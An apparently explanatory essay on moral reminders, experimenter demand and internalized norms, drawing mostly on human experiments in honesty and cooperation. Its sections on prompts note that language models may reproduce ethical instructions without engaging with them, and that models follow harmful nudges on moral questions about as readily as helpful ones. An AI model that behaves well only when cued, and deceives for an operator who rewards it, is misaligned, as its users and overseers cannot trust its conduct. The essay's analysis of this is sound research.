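# Moral Reminders and Experimenter Demand: Telling Compliance with a Cue from an Internalized Norm in People and Language Models

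## What a moral reminder is and why its effect is ambiguous

A moral reminder is a message or task that brings a moral standard to mind before a choice, without changing the payoffs. Psychologists and economists use moral reminders to study honesty and cooperation, and governments and companies use them to encourage people to pay taxes or recycle. More recently, researchers have given similar messages to AI language models. If a person or a model behaves better after a reminder, it is hard to tell why. The reminder may have prompted them to apply a standard they already held, or it may have revealed what the experimenter hoped to see.

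In a well-known experiment, reported in *The Dishonesty of Honest People*, Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008) gave 229 students a booklet of unrelated tasks. In one task, students had two minutes to write down either ten books they had read in high school or the Ten Commandments. In the next, they had four minutes to work through 20 grids of twelve numbers, finding the two numbers in each that add up to exactly 10 (such as 3.81 and 6.19). Two students, drawn at random, would earn $10 for every grid solved. Half the students kept their worksheets and reported their own scores, so nobody could check them. Among these, the students who had listed books claimed 4.2 grids on average, and those who had listed Commandments claimed 2.8. Students whose worksheets were checked averaged 3.1 whichever list they had written. It seems that the students who listed books inflated their unchecked scores by about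 one grid, while those who listed Commandments did not inflate theirs. The difference did not reappear when Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories for *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, but the original is still a clear example of the problem of interpretation.

To explain their result, Mazar and colleagues argue that people want the money but also want to think of themselves as honest, so they cheat a little, but not enough to change their opinion of themselves. On this account, people already know that cheating is wrong, and the Commandments raise the salience of that standard, meaning how strongly it is in mind when they choose. The students who reported true scores were acting on an internalized norm, a standard that a person follows for its own sake, without needing approval, reward or observation.

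A student given the same booklet could easily suspect that the study is about honesty and that the researcher hopes to see it. The researcher has just asked for a list of rules that forbids stealing and lying, and the next page offers money for a score that nobody will verify. A student who then reports a true score may be doing so only to please the researcher. This would be an experimenter demand effect, a change in behaviour caused by a participant's belief about what the experimenter wants or expects. Demand characteristics are the features of an experiment from which participants infer its purpose or the desired behaviour. Here those would be the list and its place just before the temptation. Compliance, as used here, means following a cue or request because one believes someone wants it followed.

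The original study contains one piece of weak evidence against the second reading. Mazar and colleagues asked 75 other students to predict the results, and these students did not expect the Commandments to make much difference. They guessed average claims of 9.5 grids after the books and 7.8 after the Commandments, a difference that could be due to chance. If outsiders could not foresee the effect, participants may not have guessed the hypothesis either. The evidence is weak because a participant can sense what a researcher would like from her without predicting what everyone else will do.

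Correctly guessing the hypothesis does not always change people's behaviour, either. In one of the studies in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, researchers hinted to participants either that they expected most people to favour quitting a job in a moral dilemma or that they expected most people not to. After the first hint, 85% of participants thought the study's hypothesis was that most people would favour quitting, compared with 32% after the second, yet the hints had no significant effect on participants' own moral judgments. Participants had no money riding on these judgments, so the result does not settle how people behave when they do. Still, it means that researchers need evidence to attribute a reminder's effect to demand, just as they do to attribute it to a norm.

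### How the experiments work

Both readings start from a comparison between groups, which is only as good as the way researchers form the groups. In random assignment, chance decides who gets which version. Verschuere and colleagues had experimenters shuffle the printed booklets before each session, and a cover page on each booklet hid the version inside. With enough people, shuffling spreads scrupulous and greedy people about evenly, so a difference between the groups must come from the booklets or from luck. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when luck alone would produce one at least that large less than one time in twenty.

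A control condition is a comparison group without the factor being studied. The grid experiment needed two controls, the book list for the moral reminder and the checked worksheets for the opportunity to cheat. Without the checked worksheets, a sceptic could say that recalling the Commandments had only tired people or distracted them from the arithmetic.

The treatment effect is the difference in average outcome between the group that got the ingredient and the group that did not. In the original experiment it was 2.77 minus 4.22, or 1.45 fewer grids. That number is hard to compare with a result in dollars or coin flips, so researchers divide it by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average:

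$$d = \frac{\text{average with reminder} - \text{average without}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The standard deviation here was about three grids, so the effect was about 0.48 standard deviations, ignoring the sign. *Forced to Face the Truth* (Frohly, Galbiati and colleagues, 2026) pooled more than 400 studies of moral reminders and found an average effect of 0.24 on a nearly identical scale, which would be about 0.7 of a grid on the grid task. It also found significant backfiring in 12% of the studies. A pooled average cannot be used to tell which of the two readings is right, because remembering a norm and obliging a researcher both shift it in the same direction.

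Researchers can measure cheating in a group even when they can't catch individual cheaters. The grid experiment does this by comparing unchecked scores with checked ones. Other tasks compare what people report with what chance predicts. In the die-roll task from *Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Foellmi-Heusi, 2013), participants roll a die in private and are paid according to the number they report. Honest reports of a fair die average 3.5, so a group average well above that means that some people lied.

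Jacquemet, James and colleagues (2021), in *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?*, used coins instead. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, to flip a coin ten times and paid them 10 cents for each head they reported. Honest workers would average five heads. The nearly 700 workers in the control condition reported an average of 6.33, whereas the average for an honest group that size would fall within about 0.12 of five 95% of the time. About 18% reported ten heads, which a fair coin gives about once in a thousand tries. Any one of those workers might have been that lucky, so no single report proves that a worker lied.

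Privacy may also reduce demand effects, but it need not eliminate them. Fischbacher and Foellmi-Heusi list as an advantage of their design that undetectable cheating reduces potential demand effects, and Jacquemet and colleagues make a similar argument for the impersonal setting of online work. Privacy keeps the researcher from learning who was helpful, but a participant who wants the study to come out well can still do what they think the researcher wants.

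### Kinds of reminder and kinds of task

Stating a principle is a more direct reminder than having people recall the Ten Commandments, none of which refers to the grid task. In *Do the Right Thing*, Dal Bó and Dal Bó (2014) showed some students the golden rule (treat others as you would like them to treat you) and others a utilitarian standard, on which an action is moral if it maximizes the sum of everyone's payoffs. Each message ended with an explanation that following the principle in this game meant putting all ten of one's points into a joint account.

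The golden rule message is so explicit that it could work as a plain instruction, regardless of its moral content. Dal Bó and Dal Bó therefore gave another group a bare request, a control message that suggested contributing but gave no moral reason. If the bare request raises contributions as much as the golden rule message does, the moral content was not needed.

The game is a public goods game, the standard laboratory model of cooperation. Two players each receive ten points and divide them between a private account and a joint one. The experimenter multiplies the joint account by 1.4 and splits it evenly, so every point a player contributes returns only 0.7 points to that player. Each player ends with 14 points if both contribute everything and 10 if neither contributes. If one contributes everything and the other nothing, the contributor ends with 7 and the other with 17. Selfish players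 therefore contribute nothing. The researcher records each player's choice, unlike a private die roll, so the wish to look good can influence choices more.

Recording can affect honesty a good deal. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the die-roll task in which the roll appeared on a computer screen, so participants did not have full privacy. Without a moral reminder, 95% of those who reported their own rolls did so honestly. They also used a tax game, in which participants earn income, declare as much of it as they like and lose 35% of the declared part to the Red Cross.

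An oath draws attention to honesty and also commits a person to it. Before the coin flips, Jacquemet and colleagues asked half their workers, "do you swear upon your honor to answer the following questions truthfully?" All but two agreed. The oath group reported an average of 6.06 heads, compared with 6.33 in the group without the oath, and 12.9% claimed ten out of ten, compared with 17.8%. A person who has sworn may tell the truth because lying is wrong, because breaking one's word is wrong, or because the researcher has made it very clear what kind of answer they want.

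Fear of punishment is another possible explanation. Mazar and colleagues tried to rule it out in a second experiment at two universities that had no honor system, where students signed a statement that the task fell under their university's honor system. Cheating disappeared there too. An oath's effect also depends on its wording. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in an online tax game. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

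Norm messages tell people what others do (a descriptive norm) or what others approve of (an injunctive norm). "Most others recycle" is descriptive. It carries information as well as moral weight, so someone who recycles after reading it may only have learned that recycling is normal, which is neither complying with a cue nor acting on an internalized norm.

Authorities often put moral appeals into letters, for example to taxpayers. Anyone who reads such a letter knows what the tax office wants, but that knowledge is not enough to produce compliance. Dal Bó and Dal Bó report that normative appeals had no effect on tax evasion in all but one of the earlier field experiments they reviewed, and that one mixed the appeal with other influences. A meta-analysis by Sylvia Xu and colleagues, summarized in the University of Groningen's *Moral appeals have a behavioral impact* (2026), also suggests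 this. Moral appeals had a small positive effect on average, but assertive language weakened it, even though such language makes the sender's wish clearer.

### Reminders in a prompt

A language model is a computer program that produces text. Its developers adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the program is good at predicting how passages in a very large body of writing continue. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The text the model receives before it answers is called the prompt. The user usually supplies part of it, and the developer or the operator (the business that runs the model in its own product) supplies another part, called the system prompt. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of moral judgment in language models, the system prompt for the baseline condition was a one-line instruction to answer according to the model's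 best judgment.

A prompt affects a model only while its text is in the context, because it doesn't change the model's weights. Fine-tuning is further training that does change the weights, so it affects the model's behaviour in later conversations, whatever their prompts contain.

Köbis and colleagues had people write instructions for models that would report die rolls on their behalf, and some of these people asked for cheating. The researchers added one line to the instructions that asked for cheating. In one condition it was "remember that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity", and in another it was "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". The first line is a moral reminder in the ordinary sense, while the second gives no moral reason and is close to a bare request or an order.

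For a model, the difference between them may be smaller than it looks. The student with the booklet has to infer from hints what the researcher wants. A model has been trained to follow its prompt, and the reminder reaches it through the same channel as every other instruction. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026) therefore distinguishes reproducing the vocabulary and behaviour that an ethical instruction specifies from engaging with a dilemma, which includes deliberating, taking other perspectives and applying principles consistently. Safety evaluations tend to conflate the two. A model could do the first without the second, and its answers might look just as good.

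### Where the two readings part

Both readings predict honest reports as long as the reminder is present and the person in charge wants honesty. Their predictions differ when circumstances change, and most uses of a moral reminder or a language model involve circumstances that nobody tested.

Suppose first that the reminder is gone. If it worked by revealing what the experimenter wanted, behaviour should fall back unless something else reveals the same wish. If it worked by bringing a norm to mind, restraint should also weaken as the norm slips from mind, but some should remain. With no reminder and no checking, participants who listed books took only 6.7% of what they could have taken by cheating, though they may also have worried that a score of 20 would look absurd. The norm reading also predicts that anything else that brings the standard to mind will work as well as the original reminder,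 whoever supplies it.

Changing the audience distinguishes compliance from an internalized norm more clearly. Someone who reports truthfully to please a researcher has no such reason with a stranger who is indifferent to honesty, while someone who has internalized the norm has the same reason as before. Researchers want to learn about a person's disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way across a range of circumstances, including ones not currently present. An experiment with only one audience samples very little of that range.

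The predictions differ most when the person in charge wants something other than what the reminder encourages. If a manager would be glad to see inflated figures, an internalized norm of honesty makes an employee less likely to inflate them, while a habit of supplying what is wanted makes it more likely. With such a habit, the employee who seemed most responsive to the ethics training may also be the most responsive to the manager.

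The same holds for a model whose operator writes a system prompt that rewards deceit. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) gives some reason to take that case seriously. Across nine models and 972,000 responses, models followed helpful nudges more often than harmful ones on factual questions, but followed both at nearly the same rate on moral questions, and more capable models were no better at telling the two apart. Those nudges pushed towards particular answers, so they were not strictly moral reminders. Still, a model that follows harmful nudges as readily as helpful ones would also improve after an ethics reminder, and that improvement would not predict how it behaves under an operator with other aims.

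## Experimenter demand

The idea of experimenter demand comes from Martin Orne, a hypnosis researcher at Harvard Medical School. Orne wanted to know whether a hypnotist has more control over people than an ordinary experimenter does. He needed tasks that people who were not hypnotized would refuse or soon abandon, but he could not find any. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes one attempt, in which participants had to add up neighbouring numbers on sheets of random digits. Each sheet took 224 additions, and each participant received about 2,000 sheets. The experimenter took the participant's watch, said "Continue to work; I will return eventually", and left. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up waiting for the participant to stop.

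Orne then made the task more obviously pointless. After each sheet, participants picked up a card with further instructions, and every card told them to tear the finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start on the next one. They still went on for several hours and showed little annoyance. Afterwards they said it must have been an endurance test or something similar.

These were informal trials with three or four people in each group. Orne concluded that people who agree to be in an experiment will do almost anything a reputable researcher asks, because they assume that it serves a purpose. His bolder conclusion was that most volunteers want the study to succeed and to be a "good subject", so they try to work out what the researcher hopes to show and behave in a way that confirms it. Their clues, the demand characteristics, include campus rumours, the recruitment notice, the experimenter's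 manner and the procedure itself. For example, if a researcher gives the same test twice with a treatment in between, anyone can tell that the researcher expects a change.

The adding task does not support the bolder conclusion. Participants tore up their sheets because a card told them to, and following an explicit instruction is different from acting on a guess about what someone hopes to find. Orne's work on hypnosis is better evidence. In one experiment, described in *People studying people* (Rosnow and Rosenthal, 1997), he invented a symptom. One section of a psychology course watched a demonstration in which each hypnotized person's dominant hand went rigid, and heard that this was a standard reaction. Another section watched a demonstration without the rigid hand. An experimenter who did not know which demonstration the students had seen then hypnotized and tested nine volunteers from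 each section. Five of the nine who had seen the invented symptom developed it without being asked to, and none of the other nine did.

A demand effect therefore occurs when a participant forms a belief from a cue and that belief changes their behaviour. For a student in the grid experiment, the effect is the difference between the score she reports and the score she would have reported after the same reminder if she had formed no view about what the researcher wanted. Corneille and Lush, in *Sixty years after Orne’s American Psychologist article*, recommend distinguishing the cues from their effects. Every experiment contains such cues, but they do not necessarily change anyone's behaviour.

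### Belief, motive and ability

Rosnow and Rosenthal set out three conditions for a demand effect. The participant must pick up the cue, be motivated to act on it, and be able to do so. If any of these is missing, the behaviour is free of demand.

Moral reminders differ widely in how clearly they reveal a study's purpose. Students who read Dal Bó and Dal Bó's explicit golden rule message could hardly miss it, while someone who lists the Ten Commandments may think the list is a memory test. To make it harder for participants to connect the reminder with the task that measures honesty, researchers can have a different person run the task later, in a different place.

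A more obvious cue does not always produce a larger effect. Orne suspected that the strongest cues convey the purpose of a study "effectively but not obviously". If a cue is too vague, participants who want to help act on different guesses about the purpose. If it is too blatant, some overcorrect to avoid giving the researcher a false result. In a cheating experiment, a participant who notices a heavy-handed reminder and wants to behave naturally for the study's benefit might therefore claim the extra money.

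A participant may also know what the researcher wants and not care. This is apparently why the hints in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, by Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025), had no effect on behaviour. Besides the moral dilemma, the experiments included a dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum of money to share with another. Anyone can share a little more or less, so inability does not explain why the hints had no effect in that game.

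Participants in an honesty experiment can usually comply with experimenter demand, since reporting a true score takes no skill. But a reminder can't make participants more honest if they were going to be honest anyway. In Köbis and colleagues' die-roll task, nearly everyone who reported their own rolls was honest without a reminder, so there was little room for improvement. This limits the effect of a reminder whether it works through demand or through an internalized norm, so its failure under such conditions is not evidence against either explanation.

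### What participants may be trying to do

The cooperative participant Orne described wants the study to work. After listing the Commandments, she reports her true score if she thinks the researcher hopes reminders make people honest. The same wish to help would lead her to inflate her score if she thought the researcher hoped to expose students as hypocrites.

The psychologist Milton Rosenberg thought that participants worry more about how the researcher will judge them, which he called evaluation apprehension. In the grid task, participants with this worry face a conflict, because a high score looks clever but a modest one looks honest. Those who read a moral reminder may infer that the researcher is judging their honesty, and so report a modest score. If so, the reminder should have the most effect when the researcher can link a score to a name, and little effect when nobody can.

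Stanley Milgram, in whose experiments people obeyed orders to give what they believed were painful electric shocks, disputed Orne's picture of the participant as a detective. He thought people mostly accept what an authority tells them and do it. Rosnow and Rosenthal trace the idea of the "faithful" participant, who simply follows instructions, to this dispute. Such a person would treat writing down the Commandments and reporting a score as separate tasks, so the first should not affect the second. A message that spells out what to do should affect her a good deal, and a request with no moral content should work about as well as a moral one.

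Later writers added a contrary participant, who tries to spoil the result and so would cheat more after a reminder, especially a preachy one. Frohly and colleagues found that reminders backfired in some studies. This would be expected if contrary participants were sometimes in the majority, but reminders can also backfire for other reasons.

Psychologists have tried, without much success, to find out which role participants usually take. Harold Sigall, Elliot Aronson and Thomas Van Hoose designed an experiment in which participants who went along with the apparent hypothesis would make a bad impression, and the participants chose to look good. John Adair and B. S. Schachter modified the experiment and found that participants chose to help the researcher, but another team then found that they chose to look good. Rosnow and Rosenthal take these results to mean that several motives operate at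 once. Christensen, in *Positive Self-Presentation*, reviewed the evidence, found no conclusive support for any of the four roles, and proposed that participants mainly want to present themselves in a good light. On this view, much of what looks like helpfulness towards the researcher after a moral reminder would be concern for one's own image.

### When demand distorts a comparison

In *Experimenter demand effects in economic experiments* (2009), the economist Daniel Zizzo divides demand effects into social and purely cognitive ones. Social effects come from the pressure a participant feels not to disappoint the experimenter, who is an authority. Purely cognitive effects occur without that pressure, when a participant uses the available cues to work out what to do in an unfamiliar task. For example, a student who has never seen a public goods game may read the golden rule message as a hint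 about how to play it. Anonymity should relieve the social pressure but does not remove such hints.

Zizzo defines demand effects broadly, as any change in behaviour due to cues about what constitutes appropriate behaviour. A moral reminder is itself such a cue, so a student who remembers that cheating is wrong and therefore stops would count as showing a demand effect. Norms and demand would then no longer be separate explanations for why reminders work. To separate the two, the definition has to require that the change come from a belief about what the experimenter wants or expects.

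Zizzo also argues that demand is usually a problem only when it is positively correlated with what the researcher predicts. A simple sum shows why. Let $N$ be the number of grids by which remembering the norm lowers the average claim, and let $D_R$ and $D_C$ be the amounts by which guesses about the researcher's wishes lower it in the reminder group and the control group. If these influences simply add up, then

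$$\text{measured reduction} = N + (D_R - D_C).$$

Mazar and colleagues measured a reduction of 1.45 grids. Suppose the unchecked worksheets made students in both groups suspect that the study was about cheating, and each group therefore claimed half a grid less. The two changes cancel, so the whole 1.45 is due to the norm. If only the students who listed Commandments became suspicious and claimed half a grid less, the norm accounts for 0.95 and demand for the rest. If those students instead thought the researcher hoped to catch them cheating and claimed half a grid more to oblige, the norm's effect was 1.95, and demand offset 0.5 of it.

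The harmful case is hard to avoid with a moral reminder, because the reminder is both the treatment and the cue, only one group receives it, and it points in the direction most researchers predict. Zizzo recommends non-deceptive obfuscation, which means making the study's purpose harder to guess without lying about it. Putting the list of Commandments in a booklet of unrelated tasks does this to some extent.

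### Effects that resemble demand

Social desirability is the wish to look good by common standards, whoever is looking, while demand concerns what a particular researcher wants. After a moral reminder both favour honesty, which makes them hard to separate, but they can conflict. In *The good-subject effect*, Nichols and Maner (2008) told participants the hypothesis of a study and found that they tended to confirm it, though this depended on their attitude towards the experiment or the experimenter. Corneille and Lush report that participants who scored higher on social desirability were less likely to go along with the hypothesis. Researchers therefore can't use a social desirability questionnaire to pick out the people most open to demand. They can't rely on asking participants either, because none admitted in interviews after the study to having known the hypothesis.

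People may also change their behaviour because they are being studied, even if they have no idea what the study is about. Psychologists call this the Hawthorne effect, after a Western Electric factory where workers' output reportedly kept rising even when researchers withdrew improvements in working conditions. A later critic, H. McIlvaine Parsons, pointed out that the workers received feedback on their output and earned more when it rose. An experiment by Irwin Silverman, which Rosnow and Rosenthal describe, is hard to classify. Students read a 250-word argument for giving lectures by closed-circuit television, and it persuaded them more if they knew they were subjects in an experiment. They may have felt watched, or they may have concluded that the researcher wanted the argument to succeed. Having to sign their opinions also made them easier to persuade, which fits either explanation.

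In an expectancy effect, the experimenter's own expectations influence the result. The classic example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to answer arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that the horse did worse when it wore blinders or when the questioner did not know the answer. It had been reacting to small movements, such as the questioner straightening up as the right number of taps approached, and it could do this without any idea of what the questioner wanted. With people it is harder to tell whether such an idea plays a part. Corneille and Lush cite a study by Stéphane Doyen and colleagues in which participants encountered words related to old age and then walked down a corridor. They walked more slowly if the experimenter expected the words to slow them down, and faster if the experimenter expected the opposite.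 If participants sensed this expectation and obliged, the result is a demand effect as well as an expectancy effect. If they responded to the experimenter's manner without forming any belief, it is only an expectancy effect. Published reports seldom help to decide such cases, because method sections usually contain little or no information about what could have shaped the expectations of experimenters or participants, as Klein, Doyen and colleagues found in *Low Hopes, High Expectations*.

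The norm explanation most closely resembles priming, in which a cue brings an idea to mind and the idea then influences behaviour, without the person needing any belief about the researcher. A moral standard could become more salient in the same way. A dispute over the "weapons effect" shows how hard it is to tell priming from demand. In 1967 Leonard Berkowitz and Anthony LePage reported that the mere presence of a weapon made people more aggressive. According to Corneille and Lush, Monte Page and Rick Scheidt generally failed to reproduce this, but did find it among participants who knew the hypothesis and seemed willing to comply. This pattern favours demand, though not decisively, because the people who notice the weapon most may be both the most strongly primed and the most likely to guess why it is there.

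### How large demand effects are

*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* (Coles, Wyatt and Frank, 2025) gives the broadest estimate. It combines 252 effects from 52 studies in which researchers varied explicit cues about the hypothesis. On average, the cues moved responses towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31).

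The spread of effects matters more than the average. In a new study, the effect of demand cues would probably fall between −0.46, a moderate shift away from the hypothesis, and 0.89, a large shift towards it (the prediction interval). If the true effects follow a bell curve with the average and spread that Coles and colleagues estimated, about a quarter of them are negative. Demand can therefore create a false effect, or exaggerate, shrink or hide a real one.

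The average effect of these cues is about as large as the effect Frohly and colleagues found for moral reminders. Demand could therefore account for most of what reminders do if they revealed the purpose as clearly as an explicit statement, but many probably don't. Economists have also obtained smaller estimates. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth deliberately shifted participants' beliefs about the researcher's aims in eleven standard tasks, and their bounds on the effect of demand averaged 0.13 standard deviations. In a more recent review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) judge that the potential impact of demand is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it. This is reassuring for experiments whose treatment can be separated from cues about their purpose, but less so for moral reminders, where that separation is difficult.

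Researchers cannot yet reliably predict which studies will show strong demand effects. Coles and colleagues call the consequences of demand unpredictable and ask for more research on its mechanisms. Nichols and Maner's results suggest that liking the experimenter matters. Woodley and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found consistent effects only in small groups of students who took part in person and received especially pronounced cues. Verschuere and colleagues also tested students in person, but did not replicate the Ten Commandments effect. Their result is evidence against a strong demand effect in this task as much as against a strong effect of the norm.

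### Real feelings from demand

Corneille and Lush argue that experimenter demand can shape responses in three ways. A participant who wants to meet the researcher's expectations can fake a response, reporting something she doesn't feel. She can also deliberately imagine the experience the study seems to call for, and then really have it, much as people feel fear during a film they know is fiction. Or she can produce the experience without realizing she is doing so, which Corneille and Lush call phenomenological control. They think the same ability explains how people respond to hypnotic suggestion.

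One of their examples is a 1966 experiment in which participants judged whether samples of distilled water contained salt. None did, but many participants reported tasting it, and in later interviews about 30% said they would testify to it at a murder trial. A more contested example is the rubber hand illusion. The participant looks at a rubber hand while her own is hidden, and the experimenter strokes both with a brush at the same time. Many people come to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. Most researchers attribute this to the way the brain combines sight and touch. Corneille and Lush point out that people who have only heard the procedure described expect much the same pattern of experiences that participants report. They also note that reports of the illusion are related to how strongly a person responds to imaginative suggestion. They conclude that demand could explain some or all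 of the illusion, and that the usual controls do not rule this out.

Moral feelings might work in the same way, although Corneille and Lush discuss cases involving perception, bodily sensations and attitudes. A student who senses that the researcher hopes for honesty could feel real guilt at the thought of inflating her score, and so report the true one. She would sincerely deny having tried to please anyone. Her restraint would still be a demand effect, because she would not have felt the guilt without her belief about the researcher. Sincere reports of guilt, or physical signs of it, therefore cannot establish that a participant acted on an internalized norm.

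## Internalized norms and dispositions

The circumstances in which someone follows a norm are a better guide to whether she has internalized it. The social psychologist Herbert Kelman took this approach in the 1950s, after an experiment on pressure and persuasion. Seventh-grade students heard a message about comic books that went against their views, then wrote essays giving their opinions. Kelman pressed some of them to support the message, using firm instructions and the promise of an attractive reward, and gave others much more freedom. The students under pressure agreed with the message more in their essays, but the freer students changed their minds more, as measured by questionnaires they filled in before and after. In *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, Kelman (2006) says this result helped to confirm that public conformity and private acceptance are different processes with different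 causes.

Kelman (1958), in *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, distinguished three processes of influence rather than two, because the beliefs of religious converts and victims of brainwashing really change but still depend heavily on outside support. In what he calls compliance, a person goes along to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. She does what the other person wants only when that person can observe her, directly or indirectly. In identification, she goes along because doing so belongs to a relationship that matters to how she sees herself, such as a student's relationship to an admired teacher. She does so even when unobserved, as long as the relationship is on her mind. In internalization, she goes along because the behaviour fits her own values, and she tends to show it whenever those values are relevant, though she may act otherwise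 if a competing value or the pressure of the situation is stronger.

Kelman tested this on Black first-year college students, who heard a recorded interview about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. Different groups heard a speaker who came across as having power over things the students wanted, as attractive, as a trustworthy expert, or as none of these. Each student then filled in three questionnaires: one with the speaker on the student's mind and going to see the answers, one with the speaker on the student's mind but not going to see them, and one with neither. The powerful speaker's influence appeared only when the speaker would see the answers, and the attractive speaker's only when the speaker was on the student's mind. The expert's influence did not depend on either. Wood (2000) writes in *Attitude change* that later theories have converged on a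 similar three-way division.

Kelman's compliance is narrower than compliance in the ordinary sense of doing something because someone seems to want it. A participant who fears the researcher's judgment fits his definition. Orne's good subject is instead living up to the role of a research participant, which is closer to identification than to compliance, and she would do so even if nobody could see her answers. Privacy should therefore remove the demand effects that come from fear of judgment but leave much of the effect that comes from the role. To remove that too, a researcher has to get the participant to stop thinking of herself as that researcher's participant.

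Internalized behaviour also tends to extend to other situations. In another of Kelman's experiments, people heard a recording that promoted a new science education programme. In one version, the speaker named admired groups that supported the programme and disliked groups that opposed it. In another, the speaker explained how the programme would promote personal responsibility. People who heard the explanation formed attitudes that depended less on having the speaker in mind, and they applied those attitudes more readily to other issues. If a reminder about cheating on grids has changed someone's values, she should also become more honest in situations the reminder didn't cover.

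### Norms that depend on other people

In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her 2006 book *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm by what people expect of one another. A rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know the rule and prefer to follow it provided they believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Some members also need to believe that the others might punish or reward them. Bicchieri thinks it too simple to say that people follow norms either because they fear sanctions or because they have internalized them.

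Bicchieri suggests a thought experiment to find out whether someone's preference is conditional in this way. A man who tells the truth almost automatically considers whether he would still do so if people systematically lied. He may realize, to his surprise, that he would not, because honesty would put him at a disadvantage. In that case, his truthfulness depends on other people's. Moral rules are different, in her view, because they do not necessarily need such expectations to sustain them.

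Suppose each player in the public goods game that Dal Bó and Dal Bó used must contribute everything or nothing. A selfish player would most like to keep everything while her partner contributes. Bicchieri analyses a game with the same structure, in which someone who follows a norm of cooperation likes it best when both contribute and next best when neither does. Such a player would rather neither contribute, leaving both with 10 points, than take 17 at a cooperative partner's expense, and she likes being exploited least. She therefore contributes if she expects her partner to, and otherwise keeps her points. If she assumes that her partner has read the same golden rule message, the message could raise her contribution just by changing that expectation, without changing her own standard.

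A person who follows a norm only if she thinks others do may still follow it when nobody is watching, because she accepts that others are entitled to expect it of her. But she does not strictly follow it for its own sake, since she would stop if she thought everyone else had. Good behaviour in private is therefore evidence against a wish for approval, but it does not show whether the norm is conditional or unconditional. It also does not rule out experimenter demand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) notes that people routinely cooperate in anonymous games they know they will play only once, and that many researchers would explain this by internalized norms. But the players also know that a researcher designed the game, so some may be trying to help the researcher.

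On Bicchieri's account, whether a participant is following a social norm or responding to demand depends on whose expectations matter to her. If she believes that the experimenter expects honesty, she has a normative expectation of a sort, but a social norm requires a belief about a large enough part of a group. If she would cheat once she learned that the experimenter did not care, even though her classmates would still disapprove, she was responding to demand.

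### Having, triggering, blocking and changing a disposition

Someone who has internalized a norm has a disposition to follow it, but philosophers have described several ways in which a disposition or the matching behaviour can occur without the other. A disposition has a trigger, which philosophers call its stimulus condition, and a manifestation. A fragile glass is disposed to break when struck, and it is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. If someone packs it in foam, it will survive a blow, yet it seems natural to say that it is still fragile and that the foam prevents it from breaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls such packing a masker.

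The glass packed in foam is a counterexample to the simplest theory of dispositions, which says that an object is disposed to give a response if and only if it would give that response if the trigger occurred. Researchers rely on something like this theory when they give people an opportunity to cheat and infer their honesty from what they do. But a situation may mask a person's dispositions, as the foam masks the glass's fragility. A student who inflates her score in a room where everyone else is openly doing so may still hold a norm of honesty.

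The opposite error is also possible. The philosopher David Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck. A man nearby hates styrofoam and tears the dish apart whenever he hears that sound. The dish breaks when struck, but it isn't fragile, because the man breaks it, not the blow. Philosophers call the man a mimicker. Similarly, experimenter demand can lead a student who is not disposed to be honest to report a true score.

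Masking and mimicking leave a disposition unchanged, but other processes alter it. In *Finkish Dispositions*, David Lewis (1997) mentions glassblowers, who heat-treat a new joint to make it less fragile. Moral education might change a person's dispositions in a similar way, though whether a prompt can do this to a language model is a separate question. Lewis was most interested in cases where the trigger itself causes the change. In one example, a sorcerer plans to cast a spell on a fragile glass as soon as anyone strikes it, so that it stops being fragile before it can break. In the reverse case, an object lacks a disposition until the trigger supplies it. This could happen in an honesty experiment. A student who has never thought about whether it is wrong to inflate a score may form a standard when a researcher asks her to sign an honesty statement, and then act on it. She is really following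 the standard, but she did not have it until the researcher tested for it.

Philosophers disagree about whether the packed glass is a counterexample to the simple theory. Choi and Gundersen say it isn't, because the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without its packing. Researchers don't need to settle this, because either way they would test the glass by removing the foam and striking it. But the dispute shows that "is she honest?" is an incomplete question until someone specifies the circumstances.

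### Norms in and out of focus

A reminder that makes a norm more salient works as a trigger. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, argue that norms influence behaviour mainly when people are paying attention to them, and that the effect depends on whether people are thinking about what others do or what others approve of. They tested this in places where people did not know they were in an experiment. In one study, hospital visitors returning to their cars in a parking garage found a handbill under the windshield wiper. Some had seen a member of the research team drop a handbill on the floor on their way there. Seeing this raised the share who littered from 32% to 54% when the garage was already full of litter, and lowered it from 14% to 6% when the garage was clean. Neither change was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them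 was. The researchers take this to mean that the falling handbill drew attention to the floor, and so to what most people did there.

Experimenter demand cannot easily explain this result, since the visitors had no experimenter to please and the same act changed their behaviour in opposite directions. The effect in clean places is less secure, because FORRT's teaching resource *Social Norms* describes a later replication in which the state of the surroundings still mattered, but even a single piece of litter could lead people to break the norm.

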